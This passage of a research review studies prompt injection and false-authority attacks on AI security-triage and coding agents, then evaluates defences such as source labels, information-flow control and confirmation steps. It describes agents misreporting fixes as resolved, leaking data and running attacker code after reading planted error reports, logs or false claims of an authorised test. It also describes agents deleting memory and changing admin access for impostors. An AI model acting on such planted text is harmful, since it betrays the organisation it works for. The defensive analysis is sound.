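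The total probably overstates the number of stolen accounts. In its letter, Meta calls its figure of 37 for Nebraska an upper bound because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners, and SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* applies the same caution to the total. But the total could also understate how often the system sent a reset to a stranger, because it leaves out accounts with two-factor authentication. Attackers could request resets for those accounts too, but they couldn't log in.

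This is the best documented of the criminal cases. The dates and numbers come from official notices, but the evidence for what the attackers typed is weaker and comes largely from their own video and screenshots.

### Criminals who lied to security tools and to their own agents

The criminal case closest to alert triage involves a group called TeamPCP, which used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. The group also compromised software supply chains and stole login details for AI services. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises the findings on TeamPCP from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, that draws on investigations of real intrusions.

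Like a triage agent, such a scanner reads material that an attacker may have written and judges whether it is dangerous. If it wrongly passes malicious code, that is much like suppression. The summary doesn't report whether the scanners changed their judgements, so the case shows only that criminals have tried to change them.

In 2025, the security company Check Point described an earlier attempt, a malware sample that contained an instruction for any AI model analysing it to report that it had found no malware. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, did not comply when researchers tested it. This result agrees with the laboratory tests in which plain orders failed and false authority or cover stories did better. The sample looked like a prototype, so its author may never have used it against anyone.

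Criminals also give false explanations to agents they run themselves. IOActive's *IOA State of AI H2 2026* (2026) cites logs that the research group OALABS recovered from an operator who attacked at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 logged sessions with AI agents, the models raised a policy violation only about ten times. IOActive attributes this to the operator describing every job as authorised red-team work, meaning a test attack that the target has agreed to.

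That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm without comparing similar tasks that the operator described differently. Many of the sessions may have involved tasks that would have looked harmless however the operator described them. The agents also worked for the person lying to them, whereas a triage agent works for the organisation under attack and can in principle ask the security team whether it has scheduled a test.

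### An assistant that believed it was in a security test

According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's testers convinced a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. The assistant managed the company's code repositories and the automated systems that build and release its software. The testers gave it an access token for an outside repository that they controlled on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The assistant then uploaded sensitive internal code to that repository.

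The company's restrictions on where data could go did not prevent this, because GitHub was an approved domain and the restrictions did not cover whose GitHub account would receive the code. A policy for closing alerts could have the same weakness if it let a triage agent close any alert that mentioned a valid change ticket, without checking that the ticket covered the flagged activity.

The testers' claim was presumably true, since Mandiant was assessing the company's defences, but the assistant had apparently not verified it, and a criminal could have told the same story. Confirming that a test was under way would not have been enough either, because permission to run a test doesn't automatically include permission to send the company's code to an outside account.

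An intruder's claim to be running an authorized security test would be hard for a triage agent to judge. Companies hire people to attack their systems, and those attacks set off genuine alerts that analysts may close once they have confirmed the test. An agent that never accepted this explanation would send all of those alerts to people, but intruders could reliably use it as an excuse if the agent accepted it from anyone.

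The case is evidence that false authority can work on an assistant with real permissions, but the short public account omits the number of messages, the model and the number of failed attempts. The testers may have succeeded with their first sentence or after a long conversation, so the case can't show whether building trust helped.

In other Mandiant tests, the testers may not have needed to deceive the AI. Jurgen Kutscher, who leads Mandiant's consulting business, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* (2026) that testers had repeatedly used social engineering to get into a company, then used its authorised AI for actions such as stealing data and changing policies.

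Kutscher also described environments where an attacker could change the labels that mark data as sensitive, and so bypass software meant to stop leaks. A triage agent that relied on labels for important machines or approved travellers could face a similar problem, because an attacker who could edit the labels wouldn't need to persuade the agent.

### A month with two Slack agents

Workplace chat adds the problem of several people talking to the same agent. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, Beede reports a month of testing two production agents on the chat service Slack. Saturday helped with IT and security, and DevBot helped software developers. Agents like these connect to systems such as email, meeting software, code repositories and internal documents.

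The title refers to the confused deputy, a long-standing security problem in which a program has more permissions than the person asking it for something and uses them on that person's behalf. Beede found that the agents acted through service accounts with excessive permissions rather than with the permissions of the employee who made the request. Employees could therefore get an agent to do things they had no right to do directly.

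In Slack threads with several participants, the agent also leaked other employees' email and meeting data. Even if every participant has logged in properly, the agent must track who made each request and whose data that person may see. In a SOC thread, a similar failure of input provenance could lead the agent to treat an employee's comment as an analyst's decision.

Beede also used prompt injection to make the agents misuse their tools. In one attack, an agent disclosed part of a service account's credentials. In another, an agent posted a complete phishing message to a channel that reached all staff. Employees might well trust such a message more than an email from a stranger, especially if it came from the company's own security assistant. If they then entered their passwords, the triage agent would receive alerts about the resulting sign-ins.

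In a fifth finding, which involved no deception, an agent kept its access to GitHub after someone had explicitly disconnected it. Like Meta's missing email check, this is a fault in the software around the model.

Because the agents were in production, the poster is good evidence that these faults exist outside test environments. However, its abstract gives no success rates or message counts, and it doesn't specify which findings apply to Saturday or whether either agent could close a security alert.

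### Identity and pressure in *Agents of Chaos*

The trial by Shapira and colleagues includes more detail about what people told the agents. The agents had email accounts, could run commands on their own machines and talked to people on Discord, a chat service. Each had an owner, but other people could talk to it too.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of an assistant's owner. In their existing channel, the assistant noticed that the user ID did not match the owner's and refused to cooperate. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, the assistant accepted the name as proof of identity. At the researcher's request, it deleted files containing its memory and instructions and changed who had administrative access.

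The assistant had shown it could check the user ID, but it didn't do so in the new channel, where it lacked the warning from the earlier conversation. This supports carrying a record of rejected claims from one session to the next. It also suggests that giving the model the source of each input is not enough if checking it is left to the model each time.

Another case is closer to the multi-turn attacks described earlier. An assistant had named several people in a public post without their consent, and a researcher complained. The researcher rejected each remedy as inadequate, and the assistant kept offering larger ones, starting with removing names, then deleting parts of its memory, and eventually agreeing to leave the server.

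The researcher had a legitimate grievance, which may have made the later demands harder to refuse. An attacker could use a similar grievance against a triage agent that had wrongly locked an employee's account. The complaint would be true, and the agent might then give the "employee" the benefit of the doubt on the next alert. This is speculative, since nobody in the trial asked an agent to judge an alert.

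An assistant could also refuse a request in one form and grant it in another. The assistant refused to give a researcher a social security number in an email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it did so without removing the number. A triage agent might likewise refuse to close an alert on someone's word but agree to record their explanation as background, which could influence its verdict.

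The paper describes conversations that took place on live systems, so it is stronger evidence than a hypothetical attack. But it is an exploratory study that presents selected cases. The researchers were looking for failures, and the paper doesn't report how often the assistants accepted false identities or gave in to pressure.

### Agentjacking: false error reports

An attacker can also reach a deployed agent without talking to it. In June 2026, the security company Tenet published an attack on coding agents that use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Many websites contain a public key that lets visitors' browsers send these reports, and anyone who finds the key can use it to send false reports.

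Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack in which a planted bug report includes a supposed solution, formatted to resemble Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the error, the agent reads the advice and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. That code could steal passwords and access keys from the developer's computer.

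The agent accepts the false claim that a stranger's words are advice from Sentry. The attacker writes only once, and the developer's request then leads the agent to act on that text. Telling the agent to be careful may not help much, since The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when told to ignore it.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys and reports that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors. It calls this controlled testing but also confirmed that agents ran the code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) puts the count at more than 100 companies. If that is right, the attack worked on agents doing ordinary work in many places, and would be some of the strongest evidence in this section that planted text works outside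 the laboratory.

The success rate among agents that read a planted report could be much higher than the roughly 4% found by dividing 100 by 2,388. Tenet may not have sent a false report to every exposed organisation, and many of those organisations may not have had an agent reading their errors.

Tenet's explanation of the flaw is also somewhat too broad. It argues that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether an error came from a real crash. But an agent could sometimes at least look for the code that supposedly failed, or notice that an error report had no good reason to recommend installing unfamiliar software, though the agents evidently failed to do this. Tenet sells runtime protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to argue that nothing else can catch the attack.

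Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June and, according to SC Media, Sentry added a content filter. A filter may catch the known wording, but it can't identify who wrote a report that is worded differently.

### GhostJacking: a blocked attack that still reaches the agent

Tenet presented a related attack, GhostJacking, at DEF CON on 9 August 2026. In its best-known version, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, correctly blocks a suspicious request and records its text in a log. When an analyst later asks an AI agent to review the event, the agent reads whatever the attacker put in the request.

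In Tenet's demonstration, the planted text looked like a finding from a security scanner. To fix it, the agent changed the records that direct the company's web and email traffic, which could send that traffic to the attacker. It then reported the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If Tenet made exactly ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Shah's tests of debugging agents, the same model never ran a planted command word for word. Tenet's text presented the harmful change as the solution to a finding, which may explain much of the difference. Shah's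 measure was also narrower, since an agent could do what the attacker wanted without running that exact command.

Reviewing a blocked request resembles alert triage, but the demonstration doesn't measure alert suppression. Cloudflare had already stopped the request, so closing that alert might have been reasonable. The damage came from the agent's permission to change the company's settings. An agent that could only read logs and write a verdict could not have redirected the traffic, although it might still have repeated the false finding in its report.

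It is unclear how many companies are exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) states that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. This appears to be based on the 42% that use Cloudflare and the 48% that use Datadog, a monitoring service that Tenet also attacked, but a company can use either service without giving an AI agent access to it. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup. These include six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, about 1% of the list, though Tenet may have missed others.

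None of these organisations is known to have suffered a GhostJacking attack. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) states that all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests. GhostJacking is therefore weaker evidence about real workplaces than agentjacking, although it involves a task closer to a SOC's work.

Other security tools could carry planted text in the same way. In *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the security research firm IANS, lists intrusion alerts, phishing mailboxes, fraud alerts and support tickets. Tenet tested only three services, so his list doesn't show that attacks through these channels succeed.

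The Sentry version shows how one agent can make a false claim more convincing to another. Sentry's AI agent for analysing errors, Seer, read a planted report and presented the attacker's solution as its own finding. A coding agent then relied on that finding and ran the attacker's code. Seer would have passed an identity check because it is a genuine component of a trusted service. To detect the problem, the coding agent would have needed information about where Seer got the solution.

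A false claim of this kind could also outlast the original report. Infosecurity Magazine notes that attackers can leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools. These would remain after someone deleted the log entry.

Tenet also tested an attack in which one AI agent wrote text for another and revised it after each refusal, until the target ran the attack. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet's explanation that each of the target's refusals "revealed the wording it would accept". The two agents worked in separate sessions with memory turned off. The result fits Jain and colleagues' finding that attackers learn from replies. An intruder who can't see a company's triage agent respond could still rehearse against a copy of the same commercial product.

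## Tests of input provenance as a defence

Input provenance, the record of where each piece of text came from, can protect a triage agent in three ways. Developers can warn the model that some of its input is untrusted, mark each piece of input with its source, or use software outside the model to limit what each source may influence. Nobody seems to have compared all three on a triage agent during a conversation. The evidence comes from one triage model that read planted text and from models and agents built for other tasks.

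### One maintenance claim, handled three ways

Suppose an alert shows an administrator's account copying a customer database to an unfamiliar server at two in the morning. The triage agent asks the administrator about it in chat, and someone using the account replies, "This is planned maintenance."

Developers can warn the model in the agent's instructions that chat replies are untrusted, but the model still reads each reply and judges how far to believe it. Such warnings are mostly meant to stop the model from obeying orders, and a cover story contains no order. Canale's triage models had this kind of warning and still accepted some cover stories.

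Developers can mark the input by having software attach a label to the reply. A good label would record that the reply came from the administrator's chat account, that this account is the one under suspicion, and that nobody has checked the claim. The model can then take into account that the claim defending the suspect account came from that same account, but the label doesn't force it to do so.

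Under enforcement, the reply can only trigger a lookup in the change-management record, the organisation's register of approved work on its systems. Software outside the model searches the record for the account, database, destination and time in the alert. It ignores any ticket number in the reply, because an intruder could cite a real ticket for different work. The agent may close the alert only if the search finds a matching change that somebody else approved before the copying began. Otherwise, the alert goes to an analyst.

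The lookup will sometimes be wrong. If an engineer repairs a broken system at night and leaves the paperwork until morning, the agent will escalate the alert. An intruder could also get an alert closed by getting a false change approved, though that is much harder than typing a sentence to the agent.

### Marked fields in a triage model's logs

Pandey and Bhujang tested three simple defences in their experiment with text planted in logs. The basic defence put each log field inside tags that gave the field's name, and told the model that field values were untrusted data, not instructions. The second also filtered out phrases that looked like prompt injection. The third used the tags and the warning without the filter, and restricted the output to a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

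| Defence | False authority: attack labelled benign | False authority: summary corrupted | Imitated formatting: summary corrupted | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 49% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Marked fields and warning | 15% | 44% | 75% | 17.3% |
| The same, plus keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 27% | 13.2% |
| The same, plus fixed output choices (no filter) | 33% | 24% | 38% | 11.8% |

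Marking fields and adding a warning reduced suppression by false authority from 82 of 120 attacks to about 18, a large effect for such a simple change. They barely helped with summaries of the same kind of attack, where the drop from 49% to 44% is within the margin of error.

Pandey and Bhujang always used the marks and the warning together, so their results can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The marks were also rather weak because they named the field but not its author, which left the model to infer that a visitor chooses the browser name. A mark identifying the text as written by an unknown outsider might work better, but this experiment didn't include one.

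The averages overstate how well the defences would work against a sensible attacker, because they include plain orders and fake encoding, which rarely or never worked even with no defence. For false authority and imitated formatting alone, the average success rate was about 51% with no defence, 33% with marked fields, 23% with the filter and 24% with fixed output choices.

Pandey and Bhujang included 80 harmless records in each run to catch defences that label everything malicious, but their tables show only attack success, so the defences' false-alarm rates are unclear.

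### Why an added layer can do worse

Suppression by false authority rose from 15% to 22% when a filter was added, and to 33% with fixed output choices, which seems odd. The rise to 22% could be chance, since it amounts to about 8 attacks out of 120. The rise from 15% to 33% amounts to about 22 attacks and is probably real.

Pandey and Bhujang argue that fixed choices can't stop the false claim from influencing the model, because they apply after the model has read it. They think that, with few options left, the model's deference to the supposed administrator leads it to choose "benign" more often. They contrast this with the filter, which weakens the claim before the model sees it.

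The missing filter can't explain the increase, though, because the version with only marked fields also had no filter and did much better. The remaining possible explanation is that the model had to choose a one-word label. A model that can answer freely might write that a record looks like an attack but carries an administrator's approval, which wouldn't count as a benign label. If it has to pick one word, some of those mixed answers may become "benign". But this explanation is incomplete too, because "suspicious" was one of the allowed words and should have suited the mixed cases quite well.

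The filter may have caused a different problem by removing evidence. An order to ignore instructions is a strong sign of an attack, and the model can't use that sign if the filter has removed it. In the summaries, plain orders succeeded 5% of the time with marked fields alone and 15% after the filter was added. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the failure of plain orders elsewhere in the experiment.

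The same filter cut corrupted summaries from 75% to 27% in attacks that used imitated formatting. A SOC that chose defences by their average performance would miss these differences, and an attacker who found the weak combination could use it every time.

### What a model does with a source label

Labels work only if the model gives them enough weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source of text mainly from its style, even when a tag identifies a different source. A model may therefore give a log field written like an administrator's note some of an administrator's authority, regardless of the field's tag.

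Models do take some notice of named sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or product and asked which was right. They measured how far naming the sources moved the answer:

$$\text{source preference}=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

A positive value means the source of fact $A$ added more support than the source of the competing fact. The models generally gave the most weight to government bodies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

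That order is sensible, but two other results are less reassuring. In one, all 13 models preferred a fact with any named source to one marked as having no source. A label could therefore make a chat claim more believable, especially if it gives the employee's name but omits that the account is under suspicion.

Repetition could also reverse the models' preferences, making them choose a less credible source whose claim appeared more often. An intruder in a conversation can easily repeat a claim. Schuster and colleagues used extra training to reduce this bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. Boots's test with several publishers had found no clear effect of repetition.

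Schuster and colleagues tested fairly old open models on multiple-choice questions, and the models couldn't look anything up. A triage agent can search for evidence, so it has less reason to rely on a source's reputation or on how often a claim is repeated.

Another proposal, *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), builds the labels into the model. The application labels each stretch of text with its origin, and the model's internal calculations limit how text of that origin can affect the output. The aim is to stop the model from following untrusted text as an instruction while still letting it use the text as information. Even if this worked perfectly, a false claim such as "this is planned maintenance" would get through, because it is information rather than an instruction.

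### A provenance paragraph that goes by order

Jain and colleagues tested a written rule about provenance on six of their 21 tasks. In a paragraph added to the prompt, they warned the agent that later additions, such as an appendix or an outside certification, might be injected. They told it to trust the earlier or main part of the input if a later part contradicted it. Claude Opus 4.6 played the attacker, and they ran 270 contests with each version of the prompt.

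| Agent's task | Attacker's wins without the paragraph | Attacker's wins with it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which papers to accept (false authority) | 13 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Sell items in a game (false authority) | 10 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Assess a vendor's security | 6 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| List action items from a meeting | 30 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Review code | 33 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Help with code while keeping a secret | 18 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
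| All six | 110 of 270 | 70 of 270 |

The paragraph stopped all 23 attacks that relied on false authority. Without it, all of them had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted them. The result is encouraging for users of models with this weakness, but it doesn't show that the paragraph would help a model that already resists crude forgeries and falls for subtler stories.

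The provenance rule made no difference to the disclosure of secrets, as one would expect. The rule helps an agent choose between contradictory statements, but these attacks didn't depend on a contradiction. The secret was already in the agent's input, and the attacker only had to give the agent a reason to repeat it.

The rule in Jain and colleagues' provenance paragraph depends more on the order of the text than on its source. In the paper-review task, the genuine scores came before the author's rebuttal, which contained the forged ones, so trusting the earlier text meant trusting the right source. In triage, the less reliable source often comes first. The person using the administrator's account explains the database copy, and the agent then searches the change-management record and finds nothing. An agent that followed the paragraph literally would keep the explanation and distrust the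 search result.

An attacker could exploit this by putting an innocent explanation in a ticket before setting off the alert. The paragraph would then lead the agent to keep that explanation despite later evidence. It could also lead the agent to reject a genuine correction, such as a threat-intelligence update identifying the unfamiliar server as a criminal's. Under a rule based on source, the agent would prefer the change-management record to the chat reply, whichever came first.

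Jain and colleagues checked whether the paragraph made agents less useful. GPT-5.4 judged 22 of 30 answers to harmless requests helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it, though it had written some of those answers itself. The test used only ten questions, each put to three models. The records don't include the questions, so nobody can check whether any involved a genuine later correction, where this rule seems most likely to do harm.

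### When the account is genuine and the claim is false

More accurate labels would fix some of these problems. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system that investigates intrusions using CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in cloud accounts. The system divides each record into fields that Amazon derives from the authenticated request, such as the time, network address and access key, and fields that the client supplies, such as the name of its software. This is much better than trusting every field equally, because the labels identify which fields the suspect could have written freely.

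If a thief uses an employee's stolen access key, Amazon correctly records the key, the address and the time of the request, but it has no way to record that the user was a thief. Someone reading the log could therefore wrongly conclude that the employee made the request, even though every authenticated field is accurate.

The same is true of the chat reply about maintenance. The chat service can confirm that the message came from the administrator's account, and perhaps that the session passed a second login check, but an intruder who has taken over that session passes too. A successful login is about equally likely whether or not the account has been stolen, so it should hardly change the agent's estimate of whether it has been. An authenticated employee can also be mistaken or be the culprit.

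Authentication still stops a stranger from posing as the administrator in a new chat, as a researcher did in *Agents of Chaos* by changing a display name. But the agent also needs evidence from a source the suspect doesn't control, such as a change that someone else approved. It could instead ask a person to confirm the claim through another channel.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Information-flow control is a general method for enforcing what each source may influence. Software attaches labels to data and carries them over to everything made from it. For a triage agent, the important labels concern integrity, meaning how far the system can trust the data. Under the strict version of the rule, a result is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy input:

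$$I(\text{result})=\min\big(I(x_1),\ldots,I(x_n)\big)$$

and the software permits an action only if $I(\text{result})$ is at least as high as the action requires. If closing an alert requires high integrity, an agent that bases its decision on both the change record and the chat reply can't close the alert, because the reply pulls the result down to low integrity.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this work, describes two earlier systems. CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the data it retrieves, so outside text can't rewrite the plan. Fides enforces trust and confidentiality labels while the agent runs. The survey's main lesson, which applies to cover stories, is that data can cause harm through what it influences, even when its content looks harmless.

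Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, extended this approach to agents that remember earlier requests. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice that lists a criminal's bank account. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent sends the money to the criminal. The invoice doesn't have to contain any instructions for this to happen. In a SOC, a false explanation saved in case notes could similarly mislead an agent when it triages a later alert.

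SPA handles each request in four steps:

1. A model writes a complete plan from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside data for it.
2. Software follows the labels through the plan and rejects it if untrusted data would reach an action that requires trusted data.
3. A separate program carries out the approved plan exactly as written.
4. The system stores the results with their labels, and later plans see only a description of each result.

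Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for assistants that handle email, travel, banking and workplace chat. They also tested it on a version that spreads each task over several requests. They injected instructions into the data that the assistants read.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
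| One request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks reduced the useful work completed by more than two fifths. In the single-request test of 949 attacks, they stopped only four that would otherwise have succeeded, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the others. Two of the remaining successful attacks in the longer test occurred in runs where SPA had rejected the plan, so even the 0.2% success rate is probably an overestimate.

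The attacks were a poor test of the label checks, so the checks may be more worthwhile than they look from these numbers. Most of the attacks tried to give the agent new instructions, which a fixed plan resists by design. The checks should matter more against false data, such as the criminal's bank account, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attacks only weakly test the delayed kind. They also used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and a better planner might complete more tasks.

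The design also doesn't suit alert triage well, because an analyst chooses each search after seeing the last result, and SPA's planner never receives any results. The planner can write a plan with branches, such as looking up the change record and escalating if there is no match, so it could handle routine alerts, but it would struggle with an investigation where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

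SPA also does not defend against a stolen account, because Girrens and Wang assume that the user's request is trustworthy. A SOC could treat the analyst as the user and the employee's reply as outside data, so that the label checks would apply to the maintenance claim. But SPA would still trust requests from an intruder using an analyst's account.

### How labels spread, and how to relax them

SPA loses useful work mainly because legitimate tasks often depend on outside data. The problem is worse in triage, where the agent's job is to read things that suspects have written. An agent barred from closing an alert after reading untrusted text could not close most alerts. Suppose a single agent makes 20 tool calls (searches or other actions) and reads an attacker's text on the third. Under the strict rule, that call and the 17 after it, 90% of the total, carry the untrusted label. If the alert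 itself contains the attacker's text, all 20 calls carry it.

Researchers call this spread label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of agents without using language models. Their labels marked sensitive data instead of untrusted data but spread in much the same way. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced the restrictive label or ran under it.

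With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending messages through one central agent raised the loss by about 5 percentage points over an ideal arrangement with direct links. CORTEX uses a central orchestrator, so a system like it might see a similar increase. Adding agents reduced the loss, but in some arrangements the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the number of agents. Keeping the sensitive calls with a few agents also reduced the loss.

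No arrangement prevented the loss completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to relax labels. The simulation counts every labelled call as a loss, although a real system would block only some. A triage system would only need to restrict closing alerts and could leave searching unrestricted.

Better enforcement can recover some of the lost work. The system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. One difference is that it lets a helper agent use tools and restricts their use only after the agent has read untrusted data, while designs like CaMeL's forbid such a helper from using tools at all. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that tracking information flow slows agents down considerably, but this may matter less in a SOC than elsewhere because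 an alert can usually wait another minute.

A system can also raise the trust level of a claim after checking it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a person's approval or authenticated provenance could justify looser restrictions, for example on code changes from a known maintainer. Girrens and Wang similarly propose that the software raise trust only after an explicit check and only for a limited purpose. The change-management lookup is a check of this kind. A match would let the agent rely on the maintenance claim for this database and this hour, without making the administrator's other messages any more trustworthy.

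Pandey and Bhujang recommend a related rule, which they didn't test. A triage model would have to cite the specific fields that support any benign judgement, and could recommend doing nothing only if a machine could check that evidence. The rule would probably have defeated the false administrator's message in the browser's name, because a check would have found no approval.

### Limited permissions and false conclusions

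Giving each agent access only to what its task needs is simpler than tracking labels, and many organisations will try it. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested this as part of a redesign of a system that writes medical reports. The tests covered five models and 500 attack trials, using text planted in patient records and reference material, and tampering with requests from users' browsers.

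Attacks that tried to make the agent do something outside its job, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool, succeeded 21.7% of the time before the redesign and 2.5% after it. Attacks on the content of the report were much harder to stop. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis.

A triage agent's verdict is like that diagnosis. An intruder who wants an alert closed wants the agent to reach the wrong answer while doing its normal job, so removing unnecessary tools won't help much, though it would have limited the damage in cases such as GhostJacking. Kearns concludes that someone or something other than the model has to verify the result.

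### The NCSC's assessment

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. SQL injection is an old attack in which an attacker types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command.

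David C argues that language models offer no such separation. A model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and describes models as "inherently confusable". Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI expressed a similar view the same month and compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering.

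These are expert judgements, not proofs, and a future model might work differently. But they fit the test results, in which marking and filtering lowered attackers' success rates, but not to zero. David C accepts that marking untrusted text makes attacks harder, but warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always reword. He puts more weight on fixed safeguards outside the model, and suggests that organisations not use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

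He also passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An employee can't close a security alert, so an agent that had read the employee's reply couldn't either. Taken literally, the rule would let a triage agent do little except escalate, which is label creep again. It would need an exception for claims that the software had checked.

False claims may be an even harder problem than the one David C describes. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still be misled by a false claim in the data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that a filter must detect lies to catch them, often without the necessary context. It recommends designing systems so that a deceived agent can do only limited harm.

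People disagree about how much remaining risk is acceptable. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, rejects the idea that a defence is good enough if it works 99% of the time, because databases would not be safe if one SQL injection attempt in a hundred succeeded. Triage is a little different because it was never 99% reliable. The standard agents in ALERT-BENCH dismissed at least two fifths of attack alerts when nobody was deceiving them, so a defence that held suppression to 1% would still be useful.

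Jain and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reuse a story that had worked. They took 62 series of attack messages that had each succeeded once and replayed them in fresh sessions. The attacks succeeded again in 67% of trials against the same model and in 12% against the other two. An intruder who rehearsed against a copy of a company's triage agent could therefore succeed much more often than the 1% average.

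## Confirmation steps and limits on what the agent may close

When a triage agent can't tell whether a claim is true, it can use a confirmation step, which is a check with a person or an independent system before a verdict or an action takes effect. An organisation can also adopt a closing policy, a set of fixed rules outside the model that determine which alerts the model may close.

In the database example, someone using an administrator's account copied customer data at two in the morning and called it planned maintenance. The agent could ask the employee, an analyst or another model to confirm that claim, or look for a record of the work, but confirmation would mean something different from each source.

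| Who or what confirms | What a yes establishes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The affected employee | Whoever controls the channel claims the activity | An intruder answers, the employee approves out of habit, or the employee is the culprit |
| An analyst | Someone with authority to close the alert accepted the explanation | The analyst relies on the agent's summary or repeats an unchecked claim |
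| An independent record | Somebody approved matching work beforehand | The match is too loose, the paperwork is late, or the suspect can edit the record |
| A second model | Another reading of the evidence led to the same verdict | The second model reads the same false story |

The measurements in this section come from shop agents that attackers tried to manipulate in conversation, and from triage models that read alerts without talking to anyone.

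### Asking the person whose account it is

Suppose a thief has taken over the administrator's chat account. The triage agent messages that account to ask "was this you?", and the thief answers yes. The message also reveals to the thief that the SOC noticed the copying.

An out-of-band check uses a channel the thief doesn't control. An analyst could call the phone number in the company's personnel records. The number has to predate the suspicious activity, because one that someone gave in the chat or recently added to the account may belong to the thief. In the hackers' video of the Instagram takeovers, the assistant sent its security code to an email address the attacker had just supplied, so the code proved only that the attacker could read their own email.

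Bayes' rule shows roughly how much the channel matters. Using invented numbers, suppose the agent starts with 40% confidence that the activity is benign and closes the alert at 70%, as in the earlier worked example. Suppose also that an employee who really did the work says yes 98% of the time.

| Who gets the question | Chance of a yes if the account is stolen | Confidence in benign after a yes |
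|---|---|---|
| The thief, through the stolen chat account | 100% | 40% |
| The employee, by phone, answering carefully | 5% | 93% |
| The employee, by phone, often approving out of habit | 30% | 69% |

A confirmation sent from the stolen account does not change the agent's confidence estimate. A careful confirmation by phone raises it enough to close the alert, but one from an employee who often approves without thinking raises it only to just below the threshold.

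A "no" to a confirmation request is useful whichever channel it comes through, because an attacker has little reason to give that answer. Silence shouldn't count as confirmation, since a sleeping employee won't reply, whether or not the account has been stolen.

An employee who truthfully confirms copying the data establishes only who copied it, so the agent would still need evidence that someone else approved the work. Employees can also say yes by mistake, for example by assuming that the question is about a login they made an hour earlier. Naming the database, the destination and the time in the question would make that mistake less likely.

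### Fixed checks and a model verifier in TACT-Bench

Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two automated guards on the shop agents in TACT-Bench, against customers who adapted their stories to the agent's replies. Each guard checks any action that would change the shop's records before the action takes effect. If the guard blocks the action, the agent receives an explanation and a permitted next step, and the conversation continues.

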